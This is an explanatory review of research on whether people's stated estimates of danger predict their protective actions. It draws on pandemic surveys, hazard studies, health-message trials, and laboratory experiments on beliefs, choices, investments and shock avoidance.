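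Brewer and colleagues describe two women who both say their risk of Lyme disease is low. One plans to use tick repellent in the woods and knows her risk would be high without it. The other doesn't know that infected ticks live in her neighbourhood, so she has little interest in precautions. Their answers would differ if the question began "If you don't change any Lyme related behaviors". Psychologists call the answer to a question with such a clause a conditional rating.

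The condition in a risk question has to match the decision being predicted. A researcher who wants to predict who will get this winter's flu vaccine should ask people about their risk of flu this winter if they don't get it. Brewer and colleagues warn against adjusting for whether people had the vaccine in earlier years. People may have had it because they were worried then too, so the adjustment would remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. Some sensible precautions also don't lower the risk that people rate. A chest X-ray, for example, can find lung cancer early but doesn't prevent it.

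Johnson and Kim reported the most extensive test of the three hypotheses in *Cross-temporal relations of conditional risk perception measures with protective actions against COVID-19*. They surveyed a panel of US adults six times between February 2020 and April 2021. Of the 2,004 people who answered the first survey, 764 completed all six. Each time, people rated the virus's risk to them or their family twice on a scale from 1 (no risk) to 6 (very high), first assuming they did nothing new to protect themselves and then assuming they did. They also said whether they had taken, or decided to take, precautions such as wearing masks and avoiding large gatherings.

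The average ratings in February 2020 were 2.79 without new precautions and 2.38 with them. In early 2021 they were 4.05 and 3.21. The difference between the two ratings is a rough measure of how much people thought new precautions would help. It roughly doubled over the year, from 0.41 to 0.84, as people learned what the precautions were and began to take them.

In 17 of 29 comparisons, higher ratings in one survey predicted more precautions in the next, after adjusting for the precautions people were already taking. None of the other 12 showed a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction. The effects were small, and on average the rating explained about 3% of the variation in later precautions that the other variables left unexplained.

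In 18 of 29 comparisons, people who took a precaution gave higher ratings in the next survey than people who did not, the opposite of what risk reappraisal predicts. Johnson and Kim suggest that rising deaths, new variants and changing advice left people unsure whether their precautions worked. Some people may instead have been cautious throughout, so they kept taking precautions and rating the danger as high. Adjusting for their previous answers would only partly remove this difference. The wording may also have contributed, because someone who already wore a mask and did "nothing new" would have kept wearing it, so the first rating did not describe the danger without precautions.

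The relation between danger ratings and precautions, measured at a single point in time, reversed during the pandemic. In February 2020, people who took precautions mostly rated the danger higher than people who did not, but by that October they usually rated it lower. A single survey could therefore have supported either conclusion, depending on the month.

*Changes in risk perception and self-reported protective behaviour during the first week* (Wise, Zbozinek and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 1,591 people in the United States between 11 and 16 March 2020, when few could have felt safer because of precautions they had already taken. People rated their chance of infection from 0 to 100 and said how much more than usual they were washing their hands and staying at home. The rating predicted both hand washing (β = 0.17) and staying at home (β = 0.20), after adjusting for age and other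 ratings of the danger. A β of 0.17 means that people whose ratings differed by one standard deviation, here about 27 points, typically differed by 0.17 standard deviations in hand washing. Wise and colleagues found these results in a random three-quarters of the sample and confirmed them in the rest.

They also questioned 375 of these people again about five days later. Both ratings and precautions had risen, but in the meantime the national public health agency had advised people to avoid gatherings of 50 or more. That advice could have raised ratings and precautions independently of each other.

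### Likelihood, severity and feelings

Perceived likelihood of harm usually predicts precautions better than perceived severity, although under the threshold rule people should care about both. A 2007 meta-analysis by Brewer, Chapman and colleagues pooled 34 studies of adult vaccination with almost 16,000 participants. The correlation with vaccination was 0.26 for perceived likelihood, 0.24 for a more general sense of susceptibility, and 0.16 for perceived severity. The highest of these accounts for only about 7% of the variation in who got vaccinated. The correlations were larger in studies that measured perceived risk before the behaviour and in those that asked better questions about risk.

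Wise and colleagues found no relation between perceived severity and either hand washing or staying at home after adjusting for the perceived likelihood of infection. Severity ratings varied as much as likelihood ratings, so a lack of variation does not explain this result. However, people who expected a milder illness were more likely to belong to a group of 135 who took hardly any precautions, while perceived likelihood did not significantly predict membership of this group. Severity may therefore matter more for whether people do anything at all than for how much they do.

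Some psychologists think both ratings miss the feelings that move people to act. Ferrer, Klein and colleagues (2018), in *When does risk perception predict protection motivation for health threats?*, asked 94 people about 32 health threats, from static shocks to heart attacks. People rated how likely they were to experience each threat, how much they feared it, and how vulnerable they felt to it. They then imagined they could permanently prevent only some of the threats, and ranked them by priority.

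The three ratings overlapped but were not interchangeable. Fear predicted a threat's priority better when people thought the threat was likely. It also predicted priority better for less severe threats, although Ferrer and colleagues had expected the opposite. Perhaps people give a heart attack high priority whether or not they are afraid of one. People give up nothing to use the imaginary power, however, so the task shows what they would like to avoid but gives little indication of how much trouble they would take to avoid it.

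Stuart (2023) tested whether the best predictor depends on what people know about their risk. The study, run in 2016, had 909 people read about an invented respiratory disease that was more common in rural areas and among people who spent a lot of time outdoors. Some learned only whether they were above or below average risk. Others also learned that the average person had an 8% chance of getting the disease within three years, and a third group could look up their own percentage in a chart. Everyone then said whether they would get a hypothetical vaccine.

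How vulnerable and how concerned people felt predicted their vaccination intentions well in all three groups. How well numerical ratings and comparisons with other people predicted intentions depended on the information people had received. Stuart had considered beforehand that people who had just read their risk off a chart might copy the number, whatever they felt about it.

Questions about concern may have an unfair advantage in predicting action. As Stuart notes, concern depends on severity as well as likelihood, so one question about concern covers both factors that the threshold rule multiplies. People who say they are "very concerned" may also partly mean that they are ready to act. If so, the rating predicts action because it already includes some of the motivation to act.

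Even two questions about likelihood can give very different results. For *Which Beliefs?*, Heffetz and Ishai (2021) surveyed almost 13,900 people in the United States between March and August 2020. They asked how many people in the respondent's state would catch COVID-19 over the next month, and how likely an average person in the state was to catch it in that month. The two answers should agree, because if 2% of the state's people will catch the virus, an average person's chance is 2%. On average, the chances people stated were 79 times as high as those implied by their case predictions, and the correlation between the two was only 0.13.

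The case predictions roughly followed official figures but had almost no relation to what people did. The unrealistic answers about chance predicted behaviour better, correlating at 0.20 with how many of nine precautions a person reported. The tenth of respondents who gave the lowest chances averaged 0.2% and reported 4.0 precautions, while the tenth who gave the highest averaged 66% and reported 5.8. In a later survey, Heffetz and Ishai made the case question look more like the question about chance, and the answers to it no longer followed official figures but began to predict behaviour.

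A person who answers 66% may be expressing alarm rather than making a forecast. This complicates Manski's proposal to ask people for their probabilities in practice, because someone can give two incompatible probabilities for the same event. The one that better predicts their behaviour may not be the one they would use in a calculation.

### Looking for a cause with an instrument

When economists can't run an experiment, they can also deal with common causes by looking for an instrumental variable, something that changes people's danger estimates but has no other influence on their behaviour. If people exposed to it behave differently, the difference must have come through the estimate.

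In *Risk Perceptions and Protective Behaviors at the Onset and Outset*, Costa-Font, Rossello-Roig and colleagues (2026) used bad experiences of healthcare within the family to study the link between perceived risk and protective behaviour. They surveyed people in the United States in 2020 and 2023, asking them to rate their chance of catching COVID-19 in the next 12 months from 0 to 100. They also asked whether people had become more likely than before the pandemic to do seven things, including getting a flu vaccine, consulting a doctor by phone and exercising. Higher ratings were associated with becoming more likely to do each of the seven.

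In 2023, respondents also reported whether a relative had had a bad experience of healthcare. Those who said yes rated their COVID-19 risk 9.4 points higher than otherwise similar people. Dividing the difference in behaviour between the two groups by this difference in ratings gives the estimated effect of a one-point change in rated risk. For phone consultations, the estimate was 1.23 percentage points, which implies that people with such a relative were about 11.6 percentage points more likely to have become readier to consult a doctor by phone (11.6 / 9.4 = 1.23). The estimate for online consultations was similar, at 1.19. None of the other five effects was statistically significant.

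Costa-Font and colleagues describe the causal effect as only about one percentage point, which is the effect of a one-point rise on a 100-point scale. A ten-point rise would increase phone consultations by about 12 percentage points, roughly four times what the simple association would suggest.

The method fails if a relative's bad experience affects behaviour other than by changing perceived risk. Someone whose mother had a terrible time in hospital may prefer to speak to a doctor by phone because they now distrust hospitals, whatever they think about COVID-19. This is a particular concern because the only significant effects were on remote consultations. Costa-Font and colleagues found that the risk ratings predicted by the instrument had no relation to trust in government. This makes general distrust a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out distrust of hospitals.

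The five other results are also too imprecise to show that the danger estimate had no effect. For flu vaccination, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.5 percentage points per point on the scale. This range includes zero, but also the simple association of 0.25 and effects several times as large.

### Floods, hurricanes and pollution

Reviews of research on natural hazards have mostly found weak links between perceived risk and precautions. In 2012, Bubeck, Botzen and Aerts reviewed studies of households at risk of flooding and found little evidence that people who see a high risk protect their homes. They noted that most studies surveyed households only once, so those that had already installed barriers might have rated their risk as low because they felt safer. They found better evidence that people's beliefs about the precautions matter, such as whether they work, whether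 the household can carry them out and what they cost.

Wachinger and colleagues, who named the risk perception paradox, suggested other reasons why people who see a high risk do nothing. They may think the benefits of living in a dangerous place outweigh the danger, leave protection to the authorities, or lack the means to protect themselves. All three can raise the threshold for acting. Someone who expects a public flood wall to protect them, for instance, may have a high threshold for buying sandbags. Johnson and Kim, whose results supported the behaviour motivation hypothesis when they followed the same people over time, think part of the paradox may come from testing it with one-off surveys.

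Evacuation is a single decision that people make within hours or days of a warning, and their estimate of the danger is one of several influences on it. In the Protective Action Decision Model, which Lindell and Perry developed from research on disasters, people notice the weather, official warnings and what their neighbours are doing. They then form views about the threat, the actions open to them, and the authorities and other people involved. Even someone who decides to leave may be unable to, for instance because they have no car.

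In 2016, Huang, Lindell and Prater reviewed 49 studies of hurricane evacuation. Official warnings, living in a mobile home or a high-risk area, and expecting severe personal effects from the storm all predicted evacuation fairly consistently. Many of the studies relied on interviews after the storm, so people had to recall what they had expected. Those who stayed and came through safely may not remember how worried they were beforehand.

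Researchers can also measure evacuation without a survey. Long, Chen and Rohla used smartphone location data to study Hurricane Irma in Florida in 2017. They estimated that 34% of people who had probably voted for Donald Trump evacuated, compared with 45% of those who had probably voted for Hillary Clinton. They did not find this gap in earlier hurricanes, and thought it might have arisen because conservative commentators had dismissed the warnings. The location data record whether people left, but not how dangerous they thought the storm was. The two groups may have judged the danger differently, or some people may have believed the forecast and stayed anyway.

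Pollution surveys usually have the reverse problem, because they ask people to rate the danger but do not observe their behaviour. *Risk perceptions, government role, and public protective behavior* (Dvir and Hwang, 2026) uses a representative survey of 1,207 US adults about hazards such as dirty air, toxic spills and contaminated food. Respondents ticked the precautions they had taken, such as filtering or boiling water, washing fresh produce and staying indoors on smoky days. Those who perceived more risk reported more precautions, but opinions about the government's competence had no clear relation to reported precautions.

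Dvir and Hwang conclude that risk perceptions also mediate the effects of knowledge, general concern about the environment and poor health. That conclusion depends on their assumption about what causes what, because everyone answered all the questions at the same time. Someone who starts buying filtered water for its taste may later read about contaminants and come to see tap water as dangerous.

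### Looking for more information

A worried person can check the forecast before deciding whether to leave, which takes much less effort than leaving. *Impact of risk perception on emergency information seeking behavior* (Gong, Li and Tang, 2026) pooled 50 studies with 29,014 participants to test whether people who perceive more risk look for more information. The average correlation was 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.17), so perceived risk accounted for about 1% of the variation in information seeking. The correlation was 0.08 for intentions to seek information and 0.12 for reported behaviour.

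The results behind this average varied widely. Gong and colleagues calculated that 98% of the variation between studies was due to real differences rather than chance. In some studies, people who perceived more risk searched less.

This is hardly surprising, because the studies covered very different situations. Twenty-six were about health and 15 about what Gong and colleagues call social safety, a category that includes mutual fund investors and shoppers on the messaging app WeChat. Only six were classed as being about natural disasters, and one of those was about genetically modified organisms. Gong and colleagues' own summaries suggest that two other studies were about sensation seeking, the taste for thrills, rather than information seeking. One COVID-19 study examined the reverse effect, how people's sources of information affected their perception of risk.

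There is also reason to expect a weak correlation even if danger estimates lead people to look for information. Suppose the Parks will leave if they think the chance of a flood is above 15%. Another forecast is unlikely to change their decision if their estimate is 1% or 80%, but it easily could if their estimate is 14%. They therefore have most reason to search when their estimate is near 15%. A correlation measures whether searching rises steadily with the estimate, so it could miss this pattern.

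### Trials that raise the danger estimate

Surveys leave open the possibility that some other factor affects both people's danger estimates and their behaviour. Trials can rule this out by giving a random half of the participants a message meant to raise their danger estimate. Brewer and colleagues remarked in 2004 that such experiments were surprisingly rare in research on health behaviour.

Ten years later, Sheeran, Harris and Epton published a meta-analysis of experiments, *Does Heightening Risk Appraisals Change People's Intentions and Behavior?* They included only experiments that had succeeded in raising risk appraisals, meaning perceived likelihood, perceived severity, or feelings such as fear and expected regret. The experiments raised intentions by an average of 0.31 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.23. If behaviour follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.23 means that the average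 person who received the message took more precautions than about 59% of those who did not.

This is better evidence of a causal effect than any of the surveys provide. But it measures the effect of the messages, and a message may raise someone's estimate only slightly. If the typical message raised the estimate by half a standard deviation, raising it by a whole standard deviation might change behaviour by 0.46. This calculation, like the one for the family healthcare experiences, assumes that the message affected behaviour only through the estimate.

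The messages worked better when they also strengthened people's beliefs that the precaution was effective and that they could carry it out. These beliefs matter under the threshold rule because it multiplies the probability of harm by the share of the loss that protection prevents. Suppose the Parks would lose 10,000 in a flood and would have to pay 1,500 to leave, and a warning raises their estimate of the probability of a flood from 10% to 20%. If they think leaving would save everything, the average loss they could prevent rises from 1,000 to 2,000, so they leave. If they think it would save only half, that figure rises from 500 to 1,000, so they stay.

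Scaring people may also backfire if they see no way to protect themselves. Wise and colleagues describe earlier research suggesting that people in this position try to reduce their fear instead of the danger, for instance by denying that there is a problem.

### Do the trials change only the estimate?

A health message can change behaviour in more than one way. A leaflet that says how many local people catch Lyme disease might also describe the symptoms and mention that a clinic offers the vaccine. Readers may then think the disease is worse than they had realised, or just remember that they meant to make an appointment. Even if researchers confirm that the leaflet raised people's estimates of the danger, they don't know whether the higher estimates changed the behaviour.

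Sheeran, Harris and Epton's definition of risk appraisals makes this harder to resolve, because it includes severity and feelings as well as likelihood. A message that raised fear without changing people's estimates of likelihood would count as successfully raising risk appraisals. This may not matter for a health campaign, which aims to get people to act, but it matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to know whether people act on how dangerous they think something is.

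Participants may also work out what the researcher hopes to find. Someone who has just read an alarming leaflet and is asked whether they plan to get vaccinated can see that "yes" is the expected answer, and saying it is much easier than spending an afternoon getting the vaccine. This could be one reason the average effect was larger for intentions than for behaviour.

People often fail to act on their intentions, even sincere ones. In 2006, Webb and Sheeran pooled 47 experiments that changed people's intentions and measured their behaviour. On average, the experiments strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but changed behaviour by only 0.36. Ferrer and colleagues found a similar difference in a separate group of 40 people. The priority people gave to avoiding a health threat correlated at 0.74 with their intention to protect themselves from it, and at 0.47 with how often they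 said they did so.

Some surveys don't show the gap. Johnson and Kim got much the same results whether or not they counted people who had only decided to take a precaution. Huang, Lindell and Prater found that many predictors of evacuation had similar effects in real and hypothetical storms. But predictors can have similar effects even when the number of people who act differs. A survey could correctly find that worried families are twice as likely to leave as calm ones, and still greatly overestimate how many will go.

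Self-reports may overstate how careful people are. In February 2020, more than 93% of Johnson and Kim's respondents said that they washed their hands many times a day or had decided to, and Johnson and Kim suspect that some were giving the respectable answer. If anxious people are more eager than others to appear careful, their reports will make the link between estimated danger and action look stronger than it is.

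A cleaner trial would give everyone the same description of a danger and the same ways to avoid it, randomly vary only the probability of harm, and record both what people said they would do and what they did. This is difficult with a real disease, because researchers can't tell people that their risk is 20% when it is 5%. Heffetz and Ishai's results suggest that even with true figures, people might accept the number but still act on a different one.

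## Laboratory tasks in which people state a risk and then choose

In a laboratory, researchers set the probability of a loss and what each option pays, so a hotel bill or an angry employer can't influence the choice. They can also ask someone to estimate the risk and watch the same person choose with real money at stake. If the estimate and the choice still don't match, the reason must lie in how people form and report their estimates or in how they turn them into choices.

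### How often people act on their stated beliefs

Many of these experiments use games, in which the uncertain event is another player's choice. Suppose a player chooses a row in the table below while an opponent chooses a column. The player thinks the opponent has a 50% chance of choosing left, 30% centre and 20% right.

| | Left | Centre | Right | Player's average points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
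| Top | 20 | 50 | 80 | 41 |
| Middle | 60 | 40 | 10 | 44 |
| Bottom | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Middle earns the most on average, so economists call it the player's best response to these beliefs. A player who states them and then chooses top is not acting on them, although the mistake loses the player only 3 points.

Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, had people play 14 games once each, with three options per player and no results shown until the end. Players also stated how likely each of the opponent's choices was, and earned more for accurate predictions. They chose the best response to their own stated beliefs only 52% of the time, or 59% if they stated the beliefs first. Choosing at random would give 33%.

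Careless clicking doesn't fully explain this. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker allowed for random errors in both tasks, estimated the beliefs that best explained the choices and the beliefs that best explained the reports, and tested whether they matched. They differed in most games, and the reports showed deeper strategic thinking than the choices. For example, a player might choose as if the opponent picked at random but, when asked, predict that the opponent would look for a good move.

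Other experimenters found a closer match. Nyarko and Schotter's players chose the best response to their stated beliefs 75% of the time in a two-option game that they played 60 times. Rey-Biel reported 69% for three-option games in which one player's gain was the other's loss. Manski and Neri reported 89% for a game in which players hid or looked for $10 in one of two boxes. These figures are hard to compare because random choices are more often the best response when there are fewer options. The last column below shows how far each group got from random choice towards perfect consistency.

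| Experiment | Options | Best responses | Random choice | Distance covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 52% | 33% | 28% |
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Rey-Biel | 3 | 69% | 33% | 54% |
| Manski and Neri | 2 | 89% | 50% | 78% |

Schotter and Trevino (2013) reviewed this literature in *Belief Elicitation in the Lab* and concluded that people generally base their choices on the beliefs they state. The strength of a belief may also matter. Hyndman, Terracol and Vaksman found that players acted most consistently with their stated beliefs when they were more than 85% sure what their opponent would do, but Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found the opposite.

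Some players go against their stated beliefs on purpose. Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues studied pairs who played the same game 20 times. Pairs settled on an equilibrium, where neither player could gain by switching choices alone, only if one of them acted as a teacher. The teacher kept making the equilibrium choice even though it was not the best response to what they expected the opponent to do. The teacher gave up money in early rounds to change the opponent's expectations, so a researcher who looked at only one of those rounds would think the teacher was ignoring their own stated beliefs.

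### When the estimate keeps changing

Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, expected people to act on their beliefs more often if they had better information. Their 55 participants chose one of four boxes 24 times, with different labels on the boxes each time, and won €7 if a randomly drawn participant from an earlier experiment had chosen a different box. Before each choice, they saw how up to 360 earlier participants had chosen. Afterwards, they stated how likely the drawn participant was to have chosen each box.

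Of the reports that pointed to a single best box, 68% matched the participant's choice, whereas random choice would have matched 25%. The amount of information made no difference on average.

Wolff and Folli's explanation is that people have a range of plausible values rather than one fixed estimate, and draw from it whenever they need a number. The Parks might put the chance of a flood at 10% when a researcher phones and at 20% when they look at the river an hour later, without having learned anything new. Their threshold for leaving is 15%, so they would report a danger below it and then leave.

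Suppose a draw falls on the wrong side of the threshold with probability ε. If the report and the choice use separate draws, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

(1 − ε)² + ε².

If ε is 0.2, they agree 68% of the time, so a modest error rate in each task can produce a mismatch in almost a third of cases. The formula is for two options, and Wolff and Folli used simulations for their four boxes.

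On this account, information makes people more consistent only if it supports what they already thought. Someone who expects most people to choose the first box, and then sees that most chose the third, may become less sure. Wolff and Folli found that consistency rose with the amount of information when the information agreed with the stated belief, and fell when it did not. But they used the stated belief to classify the cases, which weakens this evidence, because a careless report could both disagree with the information and fail to match the choice.

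Two further experiments do not rely on that comparison. In one, participants stated their beliefs twice, seven seconds apart, and often gave different answers. In the other, participants also said how certain they were of their answers, and uncertainty was again associated with inconsistency.

### Why people gamble on losses they overestimate

People's choices can also differ from their stated estimates in a consistent direction. Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, had people choose repeatedly between a certain loss of 3 points and a gamble with the same average loss. The gamble had an 85% chance of losing nothing and a 15% chance of losing 20 points, but participants had to learn these odds from the results. Fifteen of the 24 participants stated too high a probability for the large loss, but chose as if they gave it too little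 weight.

An earlier experiment helps to explain the choices. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared people who read the odds with people who discovered them by sampling, drawing from each option as often as they liked before making one choice that counted. One problem offered a sure loss of 3 or a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled.

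People in the sampling group typically drew only about 15 times across both options. Someone who draws seven times from the gamble has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss (0.9⁷). People also gave more weight to their latest draws, which usually didn't include a rare loss. Real hazards often resemble the sampling task, because someone who has come through a few storms unharmed may never have seen a serious loss.

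Small samples can't explain why Barron and Yechiam's participants gave high estimates, because people who have rarely seen a loss should also say that losses are rare. Random error in the reports might partly explain the high estimates. If the true answer is 15%, an estimate can be up to 85 points too high but only 15 points too low, so errors tend to raise the average.

Recent outcomes also affected the two answers differently. Just after a large loss, people were less likely to gamble, even though they gave a lower probability of another loss. That lower estimate resembles the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that an event is less likely because it has just happened.

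Szollosi, Liang, Konstantinidis and their co-authors (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, dispute that beliefs and choices conflict at all. They found that people's choices were consistent with their beliefs, but the beliefs were wrong because people expected patterns in a random sequence. Someone who thinks they can tell when a loss is coming might gamble on most turns and still believe that losses are common. A researcher who asked this person how often losses happen would find a mismatch between belief and choice, but might not find one if the question were about the next turn.

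### From forecasts to investments

Inflation is a real risk that people can place real bets on. Armantier, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2015), in *Inflation expectations and behavior*, asked members of a US survey panel to forecast inflation over the next 12 months. After some unrelated questions, participants made ten choices between two investments. One paid an amount that depended on inflation over those 12 months. The other paid a stated amount, which rose from $100 to $550 across the ten questions. Someone who expected the first investment to pay about $300 should have switched to the second when it offered more than that. The switching point therefore indicated how much inflation a participant expected.

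Stated forecasts and switching points were closely related. When people changed their forecasts between two rounds of the survey, they tended to change their investments in the direction and by roughly the amount that economic theory predicts. People whose choices made no sense given their forecasts tended to have less education and to do worse on questions about numbers and finance. This suggests some had trouble working out which investment suited their forecast.

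In Armantier and colleagues' study, people's forecasts predicted their choices even though they were not paid for accuracy. *Sustainability Preferences* (Bauer, Dong and Jiao, 2025) found that unpaid ratings of how sustainable investments would perform did not predict how people allocated their money, but estimates of returns that they had an incentive to get right did. The unpaid ratings also differed in format, because they used a scale of agreement. Armantier and colleagues' results suggest that asking for a number may matter more than paying for accuracy.

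The link is much weaker in people's actual portfolios. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2021), in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, surveyed wealthy investors and matched their answers to their accounts. When investors expected returns one percentage point higher, they held about 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolio in shares. A standard formula says the share should be

(expected return − safe return) / (risk aversion × variance of returns).

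If risk aversion is 4 and the standard deviation of returns is 20%, which are fairly ordinary assumptions, one extra percentage point of expected return should raise the share invested in the risky asset by 0.01/(4 × 0.04), or 6.25 percentage points. The actual response was about a ninth of that.

Investors who stated a higher probability of a crash also expected lower returns, and individual investors changed the two answers together over time. This makes it hard to tell whether an investor who sells is worried about a crash in particular or just expects low returns.

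Inertia explains part of the weak response. Giglio and colleagues found that changes in investors' beliefs did not predict when they traded, but did predict the direction and size of the trades they made. An investor who becomes pessimistic in March but doesn't check their account until June will seem, in April, to be ignoring their own forecast. The response was stronger among investors who traded often, paid attention to their accounts and were confident in their beliefs.

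In *Insensitive investors* (2024), Charles, Frydman and Kilic removed the delay by running an experiment. Participants stated what they expected an asset to pay and what it was worth to them. Their valuations changed far too little when their expectations changed. Charles and colleagues argue that people can't calculate precisely what their expectations imply for the price. Participants with more accurate expectations acted on them more strongly.

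Beliefs can affect choices even when the response is weak. *Beliefs About the Stock Market and Investment Choices* (2026) reports an experiment with customers of an online bank. Some believed in mean reversion, meaning that a fall in the market makes a rise more likely. The researchers told a random half of all respondents that past returns had shown almost no such pattern, and this had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Months later, the Covid-19 crash gave believers in mean reversion a reason to buy. Those who had received the information bought significantly less than those who had not.

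### Being unsure what to do

Someone can know the danger exactly and still be unsure how to respond. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, asked people how sure they were that their decisions were best for them. People who were less sure responded less to changes in the probabilities, and their choices stayed closer to the middle of the available range. Harder problems had the same effect.

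A simple version of this idea is that people average the answer they work out with a default:

decision = λ × (worked-out answer) + (1 − λ) × default.

The less sure people are, the lower λ is. Suppose people say what they would pay to insure against losing $100, their default is $50 and λ is 0.6. When the chance of loss is 10%, a risk-neutral person offers $26 instead of the expected loss of $10. When the chance is 90%, the same person offers $74 instead of $90. They look cautious about the small danger and bold about the large one, but only because they respond too little to the probability. A researcher who tested only small dangers would mistake low risk sensitivity for a cautious risk attitude.

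Stated estimates can have the same problem. Enke and Graeber note that an answer of "50:50" may just mean "I don't know". If people compress their estimates and their choices towards the middle by the same amount, the two will match even though both respond too little to the real danger. Researchers therefore need to compare both with the true probability as well as with each other.

### Expecting a shock and avoiding it

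Losing money is a mild danger, so psychologists also use electric shocks that are unpleasant but harmless. Participants see a light or a shape on a screen that signals a possible shock, rate how strongly they expect the shock, and can act to avoid it.

Lovibond and colleagues let participants cancel the shock by pressing a button. People expected the shock less once they had learned that the button worked, and expected it again when the researchers took the button away. A low rating may therefore reflect trust in the precaution. In a 2009 experiment, Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues showed that avoidance can keep people expecting a shock. They stopped giving shocks after the signal but let some participants keep pressing the button. Those participants still expected a shock when they later had no button, whereas participants who had faced the signal without a button had learned that it was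 now harmless.

People's avoidance can change while their estimate of the risk stays the same. Pittig and Dehler (2019), in *Same fear responses, less avoidance*, offered some participants a reward for choosing the option that might lead to a shock. The reward made them avoid that option less often but did not lower their expectation of a shock. The threshold rule predicts this, because avoiding that option now meant giving up the reward.

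Vervliet and Indekeu (2015) removed the button that prevented the shock until participants learned that the signal no longer led to one and rated it as less dangerous. When the button came back, many participants started clicking it again despite their lower ratings. This could also be consistent with the threshold rule, because clicking takes almost no effort and even a 1% chance of a shock would justify it.

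In a study of habit, Gillan and colleagues (2014) trained 25 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder and 25 others to avoid shocks to either wrist by pressing pedals. After extended training, the researchers disconnected the electrodes from one wrist while the participants watched. The people with the disorder were more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist, and they reported an urge to press. The two groups gave similar ratings of how much they expected a shock, so a difference in estimated danger is unlikely to explain the difference in pressing.

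### Does asking for an estimate change the choice?

All of these experiments ask people for estimates, and asking might change the choices the researchers want to explain. Economists have tested this with public goods games. Each player decides how much money to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally among the group. If the experimenter doubles the pot and there are four players, each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to every player, so the contributor loses 50 cents while the group as a whole gains a dollar.

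Croson (2000) found that players contributed less when they had to predict what others would contribute, though the difference had almost disappeared by the last round. Gächter and Renner (2010) found instead that players who made predictions contributed more, and that the difference grew over ten rounds. In *Thinking Like a Game Theorist*, Wilcox and Feltovich ran an experiment similar to Croson's and found no effect, but had no fully satisfying explanation for why their result differed from Croson's.

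Rutström and Wilcox (2008) think, in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, that asking people to state their beliefs matters when their gut reaction and considered judgement disagree. In their game, one player won $3.80 if she chose "up" and her opponent chose "left", 20 cents if she chose "down" and her opponent chose "right", and nothing otherwise. The opponent won 20 cents in the other two cases. Up was therefore her best response unless she thought the chance of left was below 5%. But an opponent who expected her to choose up would choose right, and the $3.80 prize might tempt her to choose up without considering this.

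Each pair played 36 rounds together. In 46 pairs, players stated a probability before each round and earned a little money for accuracy. In another 46, they only guessed the opponent's choice, and in 40 pairs they were asked nothing. Stating probabilities changed the behavior of the players with the $3.80 prize, but not that of their opponents. Guessing had no clear effect. Rutström and Wilcox estimated that players who were asked nothing needed perhaps 20 rounds to form beliefs as accurate as those that players who stated probabilities had from the start.

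Schotter and Trevino think the questions' effect on behaviour may not be a serious problem, because the questions just help people reach the behaviour they would eventually have learned. This argument is useful to researchers studying how people play after long practice. It is weaker for decisions that people make once, such as whether to leave before a flood, because they have no chance to learn through repetition.

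Asking only a random half of the participants for estimates shows how much the question changes the average choice, but it provides no estimates from the people who weren't asked. Researchers can get unaffected choices and estimates from the same people by asking for the estimates, without warning, after they have made all their choices. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker did this with some groups and asked others for their beliefs first. The order made little significant difference to how people played. However, people may adjust a late estimate to fit what they have already done.

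Randomly varying the order helps detect both problems. If people who estimate first choose differently from those who choose first, the question has probably affected the choice, and if their estimates differ, the choice has probably affected the estimate. In the earlier experiment that supplied the choices for Wolff and Folli, participants stated their beliefs before each game, after each game or in a separate block at the end, and the researchers saw no systematic differences. Paying for only one of the two tasks, drawn at random, also stops people from using one answer to insure against a loss on the other.

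A finding of no difference is convincing only if the experiment was large enough to detect one. Rutström and Wilcox ran simulations beforehand to choose the number of pairs and rounds, partly because they suspected some earlier experiments had been too small.

### Can people tell what moved them?

Even if asking changes nothing, people may not know the beliefs behind their choices. Rutström and Wilcox suggest that a player may notice only a leaning towards one option and then have to guess at the belief behind it. In their study, beliefs calculated from the opponent's past moves could predict choices better than the beliefs players stated. Nyarko and Schotter had found the opposite in their own game.

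Psychologists have also asked whether people know why they did something. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't, and that their explanations are plausible theories an outsider could also have come up with. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned the position, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

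Newell and Shanks objected in a 2014 review that position may have affected the choice only indirectly. Shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right and preferred the pair they had seen most recently unless it seemed worse. If so, they could have been right to deny choosing a pair because of its position, and an interviewer who asked how they had compared the stockings might have got an accurate answer.

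Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to test explanations more directly. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter secretly handed over the photograph the person had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Many who missed a swap justified the choice with details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) found a similar effect when 100 people chose between pensions. Participants detected at most 37% of the swaps.

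This effect, called choice blindness, shows that people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, but not that explanations of real choices are always invented or that people cannot report an estimate before choosing. If a researcher asks a family after a flood whether fear made them leave, they have to explain their past behaviour. When asked during the flood how likely the water is to reach the house, they can report a thought they may be having at that moment.

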